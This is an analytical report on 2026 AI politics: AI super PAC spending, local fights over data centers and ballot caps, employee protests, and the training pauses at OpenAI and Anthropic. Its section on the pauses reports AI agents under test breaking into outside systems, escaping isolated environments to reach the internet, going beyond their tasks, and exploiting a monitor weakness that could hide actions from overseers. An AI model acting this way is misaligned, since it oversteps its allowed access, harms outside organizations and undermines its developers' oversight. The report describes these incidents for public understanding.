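Bores was one of at least four state legislators who wrote AI bills and sought another office in 2026. Wiener and Rutinel are going to Congress. Fiefia, whose bill the White House had attacked, beat a sitting senator in a Utah Senate primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Bores was the only one of the four to lose, by about four points. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for only two more campaigns as expensive as the one against him. It can raise more, but the threat of such spending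 works best when the group can repeat it often.

Leading the Future helped some politicians who do not share its views. Donalds, who won in Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries in the House, now calls for federal safeguards. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. Jacquez wants more regulation, but the exit polls give his prediction some support.

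The super PACs probably did more to publicize AI regulation than to frighten people away from it. They may still succeed in blocking laws, because opponents can stop a bill by winning in any one of the House, the Senate or the White House. Leading the Future's spokesman similarly noted after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network also helped members who write the bills. For example, it supported Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

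Governors and legislative leaders negotiated the changes to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act in private, before any of the voting, when few voters were watching and the companies had lawyers who knew every clause. That fits Mancur Olson's prediction that small groups with a lot at stake organize more effectively than large, diffuse ones. A campaigner with limited money would probably have more effect working on a bill in its last two weeks than working on an election.

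### Who benefits from each side

Most funders of the two networks profit from AI. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in OpenAI. Amodei and Anthropic would gain if safety rules made customers trust Anthropic more, or cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic. SB 53 requires a published safety plan, which Anthropic already had. Andreessen Horowitz and other critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would keep smaller companies out.

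The accusation is weak for the laws that passed, because their revenue threshold exempts small companies. Anthropic has also supported rules that many of its rivals opposed. But it asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, and the laws it has endorsed place little burden on it. Neither network is campaigning for a moratorium on training. People who want one can work with Public First on audits and incident reports, but they will probably lose the support of its main donor, Anthropic, once a proposal threatens to stop the company's own work.

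The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, is a possible alternative. It began in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed candidates. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina and more than $1 million against Flint in Montana and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, according to White and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. All three lost, but Buckhout and Flint were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, so Gomez's defeat is better evidence that the group can influence a race.

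## Local opposition to data centers

No state law on frontier models stops a developer from training one, but developers still need data centers, and counties, towns and utilities make most of the decisions about where those can go. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* notes that even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays.

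### What local officials can refuse

A data center developer usually seeks four things from public bodies or utilities. The zoning code has to allow data centers on the land, and for farmland this often means a vote by a town council or county board. The local water system may have to supply cooling water. A utility has to connect the site to the grid, sometimes with a new substation and power lines that need separate approvals. Developers also commonly ask for tax breaks. Losing a tax break can make a project unattractive, even though it remains legal. According to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, cuts to tax breaks contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota.

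Developers can get around some refusals more easily than others. A developer can generate its own electricity, or use less water by using more power. But if the zoning code forbids data centers, it has to move, sue or wait for different officials. Voters can also remove officials who support data centers. In June 2023, residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month.

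### A refusal in Missouri and a defeat in North Dakota

In 2023 a large technology company approached the leaders of Peculiar, Missouri, a city of about 6,000 people near Kansas City. Residents heard about it in January 2024, when Mayor Doug Stark announced a $1.5 billion data center project without naming the company behind it. The developer, Diode Ventures, wanted up to seven buildings on 504 acres, next to a new substation and high-voltage lines, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. City officials made the required zoning change, adding data centers to the uses allowed in the light industrial zone.

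According to *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026), a resident named Chad Buck started a Facebook group against the project that grew to almost 1,000 members, about a sixth of the city's population. Company representatives met residents, sometimes in their homes, but when this changed few minds, the representatives began meeting only with the mayor and the city administrator. That made residents angrier, and they filled the public meetings.

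In October 2024 the city's planning commission split 3–3 on whether to reverse the zoning change, and the elected aldermen then voted unanimously for the reversal. Bassett reported in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center* that Alderman Robert Wells said city staff had misled the aldermen by comparing data centers to computer manufacturing and leaving out how much water and power data centers needed. Stark blamed a "boisterous and ill-informed group". The opposition took about nine months and very little money. Without the company's name, nobody can check whether it built the data center elsewhere, so it is impossible to say whether the opponents delayed anyone's AI.

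Opponents of a large data center in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800, started too late. Thornton and Ford reported in Business Standard that construction began in 2025, less than a month after residents learned of the project. The builder was Applied Digital, and the eventual customer was Oracle. Michael Swartz, a resident, needed 40 signatures to put a measure slowing industrial development on the ballot, and his group collected 91 in three days. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and the chamber sent a mailer for every one that Swartz's group sent. On November 3, 2026, about three-quarters of the voters rejected it. Swartz complained about how the town had worded the question, saying that "even I would've voted no".

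By then the builders had been at work for about a year, and Harwood had more to lose than they did. Town council member Chris Higgins said that if the measure passed, Applied Digital might try to take its land out of the town, which would have left Harwood with the same data center next door and none of the tax revenue. The company had already changed its plans once, after objecting to fees in nearby Fargo. In Peculiar, by contrast, the aldermen could still say no because the project needed a zoning change and construction had not started.

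### Counting the stopped projects

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a research group. Its *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in 49 states by the end of March. In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, while the number of groups rose to 843. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that another tracker, Relae, counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

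| Period | Projects | Announced value | What the tracker counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled only |

Relae's figure leaves out delays, so it can't extend the earlier series. Even a single tracker's totals can be inconsistent. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* puts the 2025 value at $152 billion in one paragraph and at least $156 billion in another.

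News reports often don't distinguish between blocked and delayed projects. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes every project as blocked in its headline, but as "blocked or delayed" in the text. Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when officials permanently reject it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. A delayed project is no longer on its original schedule, but the developer is still trying to build it. If a developer withdraws a plan and proposes a similar one nearby, Data Center Watch counts the second as a separate project and the first as still blocked.

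Data Center Watch's first report, which covers the period to March 2025, lists each project and counts $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. A few large projects make up most of both totals. Tract's project in Arizona accounts for $14 billion of the blocked total. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Another blocked developer, DC Blox, returned to its site in Virginia with a building a third of the size. Without these two, the blocked projects come to about $3.3 billion. More than half of the delayed total was a single $24.7 billion project in Virginia, which had been rezoned but was still in court. Data Center Watch sells the project lists behind its later reports, so most readers can't check the 2026 totals in the same way.

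Projects also stop for reasons other than opposition. Data Center Watch warns against attributing delays to opposition alone, and the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) points out that many of the listed delays came from permitting or regulatory changes.

The dollar figures measure developers' planned spending, mostly before they had spent much of it. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a developer less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, and between $8.4 million and $14.7 million per megawatt once the chips have arrived. For a 250-megawatt site, that is less than $250 million before construction and at least $2.1 billion after the chips arrive. Opponents could therefore do the most financial damage late in a project, when it is legally hardest to stop.

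Developers would never have built many of the announced projects anyway. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that developers will complete about 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030. If the projects blocked or delayed in early 2026 were typical, developers would otherwise have built roughly $52 billion of the $130 billion total.

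Opposition can increase the number of proposals. Suppose a developer needs five data centers and half of its proposals succeed. It makes ten proposals and loses five. If opposition cuts the success rate to a quarter, the developer has to make 20 proposals and loses 15. Cancellations triple, but the developer still gets its five data centers. Morning Energy expects developers to respond in roughly this way, by keeping more backup sites.

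### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to a legal summary in the National Law Review. Morning Energy instead counted 44 wins for limits in 45 votes, with median support of about 77 percent both in counties that Trump won in 2024 and in counties that Kamala Harris won. Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, counted nearly 40 measures. In all three accounts, the industry lost almost every vote. Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

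The counts are more reliable than some descriptions of what people voted for. Capital B says voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centers or halted all planned ones, but the National Law Review describes many of the measures as narrower. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, caps a data center's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others limit its size, require voters to approve large projects, or halt approvals for a short time, such as 180 days, while officials write rules.

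A 180-day halt may delay a project by much less than 180 days. If the developer already expects to wait two years for a grid connection, the halt can begin and end during that wait without delaying the project.

Many approved projects are also exempt from the new limits. In much of the United States, a developer with a valid permit has a vested right to finish under the old rules, though some states also require that construction has started. Companies that own approved sites may even gain from the vote, because they can charge higher rents when fewer new buildings compete with them. Frontier developers that already have sites or long leases are in a good position, while newcomers have to pay more or look further away, which works against the goal of slowing the leaders.

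### What a 25-megawatt cap allows

A cap on electricity is also a rough cap on training compute. A 700-watt chip, such as Nvidia's H100, uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 of them. The table uses the same computing speed per chip as the earlier estimates of training time. The last column assumes that later chips do four times as much work with the same electricity.

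| Training run | 25 megawatts, H100-type chips | 25 megawatts, chips four times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU threshold) | 16 days | 4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (the California threshold) | 161 days | 40 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (about the size of Grok 4) | 2.2 years | 201 days |

With today's chips, the cap works fairly well against the largest training runs, since no leading developer would spend more than two years on one model. But it does not stop a run that European law treats as a systemic risk. It also weakens as chips improve, because voters limited megawatts, not computation.

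Voters didn't choose the 25-megawatt threshold with any of this in mind. The National Law Review explains that thresholds in this range roughly separate what people consider a normal data center from the enormous ones built for AI. Critics say the thresholds rely on outdated figures for the size of an average facility.

A developer could try to split a run among several sites that each stay under the cap. Finishing a run the size of Grok 4's in 72 days takes about 200,000 chips and 280 megawatts, which would have to be spread across 12 sites. The chips have to exchange data constantly during training, so this would be slower and more expensive than using one building. Most developers would find it simpler to build in a county without a cap.

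### Texas and the wider moratoria

Some local governments have started to act before any developer proposes a data center. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several, including Independence County, Arkansas, which adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Minnesota. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that more than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centers during the year.

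A developer can't escape a statewide moratorium by moving to the next county. In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed one. Maine's failed by one vote in the House, while New York adopted a one-year pause on permits for large data centers.

The most surprising pause was in Texas, which has more planned capacity than any other state. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, froze new grid connections for data centers while ERCOT, the state's grid operator, audited the requests. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. In September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for the same projects. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports that analysts at BloombergNEF thought the August freeze could delay a fifth of all the capacity planned in the country.

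The permit freeze lasted about two months. Abbott lost re-election on November 3, and the regulator resumed its work two weeks later. Within days it had approved 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers, according to the state's permit database (Thomas 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). The first permit appears to have gone to Elon Musk's SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The freeze on grid connections is still in force in early December, and ERCOT aims to finish its audit reports on December 10.

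Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from January 19, 2027, until the legislature passes protections for residents. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states, including Texas, where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. It puts those states' share of the country's planned capacity at 41 percent.

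The likely delay is far smaller than that. Rystad Energy estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5 percent of what it expects developers to add nationally by the end of 2030. At the average pace in its forecast, that is about five weeks of construction. Rystad's percentages are lower because Cleanview counted everything that developers had planned, while Rystad left out projects it considers unlikely. Only 16 percent of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. If the pauses last another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, but Rystad expects most of that to be running by the end of 2030 anyway.

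Hinojosa's moratorium may also spare projects that already have permits. If it does, a chip shortage would threaten their builders more than the moratorium would, an analyst at the research firm Modo Energy told Zeitlin in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. Announcing a pause two months ahead gives developers time to apply for any permits still available.

In Congress, H.R. 9442 would impose a national moratorium on data centers. It will lapse in January, like the bill to ban superintelligence, and a new version would face the same 60-vote rule in the Senate and the same president. It would have better prospects in the House, where Representative Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the floor, is calling for a national moratorium. A federal law would stop developers from playing states off against each other, but they could still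 build abroad.

### Whether frontier AI has slowed

So far the industry has grown much faster than opponents have blocked its projects. Companies leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of data center capacity in North America in the third quarter of 2026, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), a Greek summary of a report by the market analysts DatacenterHawk. Relae counted $64 billion of projects canceled in the same quarter. At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips, that would buy 1.7 gigawatts. But developers often leave chips out of the announced price. Data Center Watch lists two projects in Virginia with both a price and a size, and each comes to $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Relae's total is 6.4 gigawatts, still less than half of what companies leased.

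A data center can be leased before it is built, and many are late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 would miss their dates. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as the reasons. Opposition is probably not the largest of these, since Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than it expects the pauses to delay.

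Local opponents may be doing more damage by making banks wary of financing data centers. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that American lenders now look more closely at local support and permits before they finance a data center, because they don't want to fund a project that a town later stops. Lenders have a reason to care about local opposition even if they think AI is perfectly safe, which gives it an advantage over a divestment campaign. This pressure hurts developers that rely on loans much more than it hurts Alphabet or Microsoft.

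Losing a site also hurts a developer more when there is no spare space to rent. Worldwide, the vacancy rate in leased data centers fell from 3.5 to 1.8 percent in a year, so a developer that loses a site may have to wait for another. Even so, the effect on its models could be modest. If the computing power available to leading developers grows fourfold each year, a developer that loses a fifth of its capacity is about two months behind where it would have been, and one that loses half is six months behind. No count of blocked projects shows that a frontier developer has lost anything close to a fifth.

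Meanwhile, the largest projects continue. Kern reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by September, with an estimated 618 megawatts. ABI Research expects the 70 gigawatts already under construction in the United States to go ahead largely as planned. It thinks the 276 gigawatts still in planning are at greater risk, but expects much of the demand to move. It expects large training clusters to go to remote sites with their own power plants, to federal land, and to places such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. But most of the moves documented so far, such as Tract's in Arizona, have been over short distances.

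### What the neighbors want

Most of the 843 local groups object to data centers for reasons other than fear of AI itself, so they may not be a ready-made movement for people who have that fear. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts by whether they supported or opposed data centers. Opposing posts outnumbered supporting ones by 2.6 to 1. When the paper grouped the opponents' arguments by subject, about 43 percent concerned water, power and other resources, 34 percent concerned secrecy and how officials chose the site, and most of the rest concerned politics and corporate accountability. Extinction was not a separate subject.

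Reddit users aren't typical of the people who attend zoning hearings, and Koyama and colleagues counted news of a rejected data center as a post opposing data centers, which may exaggerate the opposition. Surveys suggest similar motives, though. In a 2026 Pew survey they cite, 38 percent of Americans said data centers raise home energy costs, and 6 percent said the opposite.

A company can satisfy these opponents and still train its model. It can pay for its own grid connection, use less water and put up a wall against the noise. Rystad notes that most of the winning candidates for governor campaigned on making data centers pay their costs, and such rules may outlast any moratorium. Virginia, for example, will require companies that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security. For a one-gigawatt site, that is up to $1.5 billion,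 or about 4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost. This may deter a speculator with no customer, but it won't deter a frontier developer. Pi and colleagues include strategic concessions of this kind among the ways that institutions limit their accountability.

A coalition would still have some advantages. The neighbors are the kind of small group that Mancur Olson expected to organize well, and they belong to both parties. When Data Center Watch reviewed politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55 percent were Republicans. Safety campaigners could bring money, lawyers and national attention. But Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a data center in Utah, has claimed that groups opposing these projects take Chinese money. Experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence for this. A safety group that paid for local campaigns without naming its donors would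 make such accusations easier to believe.

Neighbors and people who fear superintelligence might also disagree about what to build. Moving a data center to a desert or to Norway satisfies its neighbors, but someone who fears superintelligence gains nothing from the move and may lose some ability to watch the project. Caps of 25 megawatts encourage small sites, which outside trackers are most likely to miss. A few enormous data centers in countries with strong regulators would be better for monitoring.

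Residents' and trackers' interests overlap most on disclosure. Residents resent learning about a project after officials have signed secrecy agreements, and trackers often can't find out which AI developer uses a data center. Some states have already restricted these agreements. A town could require the company building the site to disclose the final customer and the site's total power before the zoning vote. The company would probably accept that more readily than a cap, and trackers would learn which AI developer would use the site before construction began.

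## Employees, incidents and the company pauses of 2026

A town can make a developer reveal who will use a data center, but only people inside the AI company know what it is training there. Employees can refuse to do the work, and their managers can stop it without waiting for a vote or a permit.

### Project Maven

The best-known refusal came at Google in 2018, over Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video program. Google's part in it became public in March. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

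Pi and colleagues mention the protest as one that halted a contract. Google's contract did end, but the Maven program continued. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. In May 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's contract had been worth at least $9 million. The protesters had asked Google to leave Maven, and it did, but nearly all of its work went to other contractors.

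Google dropped the weapons promise on February 4, 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later, Google accepted one of the Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, about 22 times the minimum reported for its Maven work.

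Other protests at Google achieved less. From 2021, employees campaigned against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices.

Employees can also use their power to keep a company going. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them had expected to sell OpenAI shares at a high price. Any plan that relies on employees to stop a frontier developer has to account for how much of their wealth depends on the company.

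### What outsiders learned late

In 2026 developers tested their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, on difficult hacking and research problems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed since July that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into outside systems, so far without serious consequences.

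Outsiders often learned of these cases months later. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the public learned of it only in September. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed this on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A campaigner choosing a target in August would not have known about the Gemini break-ins.

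The developers did not always know about these incidents either. Anthropic did not discover that Claude had broken into three organizations until its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. Hugging Face detected an intruder about a week before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

Reporting laws have not closed this gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a separate incident involving the software library RubyGems and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one. This may be partly because lawyers disagree about which incidents the Act requires companies to report.

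### The pauses in order

On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training later resumed under tighter restrictions. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of longer delays.

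| Company | What stopped | Main reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in; signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold when OpenAI announced it in August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning environments | Security and alignment, after its own models' break-ins | Several weeks for the training environments |
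| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behavior in tests | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Time for better security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes after it and uses feedback to improve how the model behaves. OpenAI announced the first two delays on August 18. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes them to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI wrote in *pacing our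 model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products. It continued smaller training runs to see how the model behaved before starting the largest one.

The September pause began on the 20th, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and ended on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its isolated test environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

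OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed the pause was still in force. They also could not be sure the repairs were complete. On October 22, two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

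Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January is the longest of those with a stated length. The company will wait longer if its security and alignment have not improved enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Some of this work has a commercial use too, since better protection for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, keeps competitors from stealing them.

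The net delay will be shorter than six weeks. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a note in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. If it recovered a third, for example, the net delay would be four weeks.

Reports disagree about whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, but most other accounts describe only a delay in training. Even if Eadicicco is right, customers already had new models to use, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

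### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted governments to have the option later, if AI began to improve faster than people could manage.

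The letter differed from the Maven protest in that its signers included Amodei, two of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Google's employees had made a demand that their managers could meet or refuse, whereas the 2026 letter was a joint request from managers and employees that only governments could grant. This gave the letter more weight in Washington but left the signers' employers free to continue as before.

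### What the executives proposed

Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies had to slow how fast they made models more capable. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also pointed to the Hugging Face agents, which had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and worried that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

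He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He believed that researchers could now learn more, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger if they spent it on alignment.

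His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply does not endorse any particular policy.

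On November 30 Amodei turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
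2. A government agency or licensed auditor would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and officials could extend the wait.
5. Officials could stop work on a model that reached a set level of ability without safety and security to match.

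The second and fifth principles would let officials refuse a training run, a power that none of the state laws gives them. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the law.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human involvement. If a developer takes six months to produce each generation, and the work depends entirely on having the newest model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the number of generations per year by between a quarter and a third. If AI did nearly all the work and could produce a generation in a week, the rule would have a much larger effect, limiting the developer to at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

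Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself. That would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it is useful as a trial but would not slow self-improvement much. During the wait, the company can still use a model for safety research once it has judged the model safe for internal use.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold of ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models.

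They suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5.

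Perplexity would make a poor legal limit by itself. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in the summer, so a limit on perplexity could miss some of the most important progress. OpenAI proposes using other tests as well, but Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They want developers to agree on standards, while Amodei wants a law.

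Supporters of a ban thought even Amodei's version was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar's reply, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

### Why the companies stopped

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. It shut down the training service after finding that its agents had compromised its systems, and it began the September pause on the day a model escaped. OpenAI had also recently made a public promise to slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard, which it would have broken by continuing. Other embarrassments may have added to the pressure in September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that shortly before the pause became public, people learned that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites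 and found developers' access keys on one of them.

Employees probably mattered most in the GPT-6.1 Astra case, since KTVU says the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. They also influence companies through the job market. Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies could still respond to what recruits tell them, but this influence works slowly and cannot explain a pause that began in a day.

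No regulator ordered any of these delays. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, after OpenAI announced its first pause. The prospect of new laws is a more plausible influence on Anthropic's November decision, because Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says their victories made safety legislation more likely, and a company that has already adopted a rule is better placed to advise on its wording.

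The influence of liability on the pauses is harder to trace, because none of the companies has given it as a reason. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. A company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend a pause after the first such case, because a second would look careless.

Some people read the September essay cynically, as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock listing, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That theory fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the listing, when it already had the money. The announcement did not hurt the company, whose shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before.

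### Promises that can change

Anthropic had earlier made a stronger promise than any of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version of the policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

By that standard, Anthropic could have gone ahead in November, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that its leaders will sometimes do more than their policy requires, though the change in February suggests they will also rewrite the policy when it becomes too burdensome.

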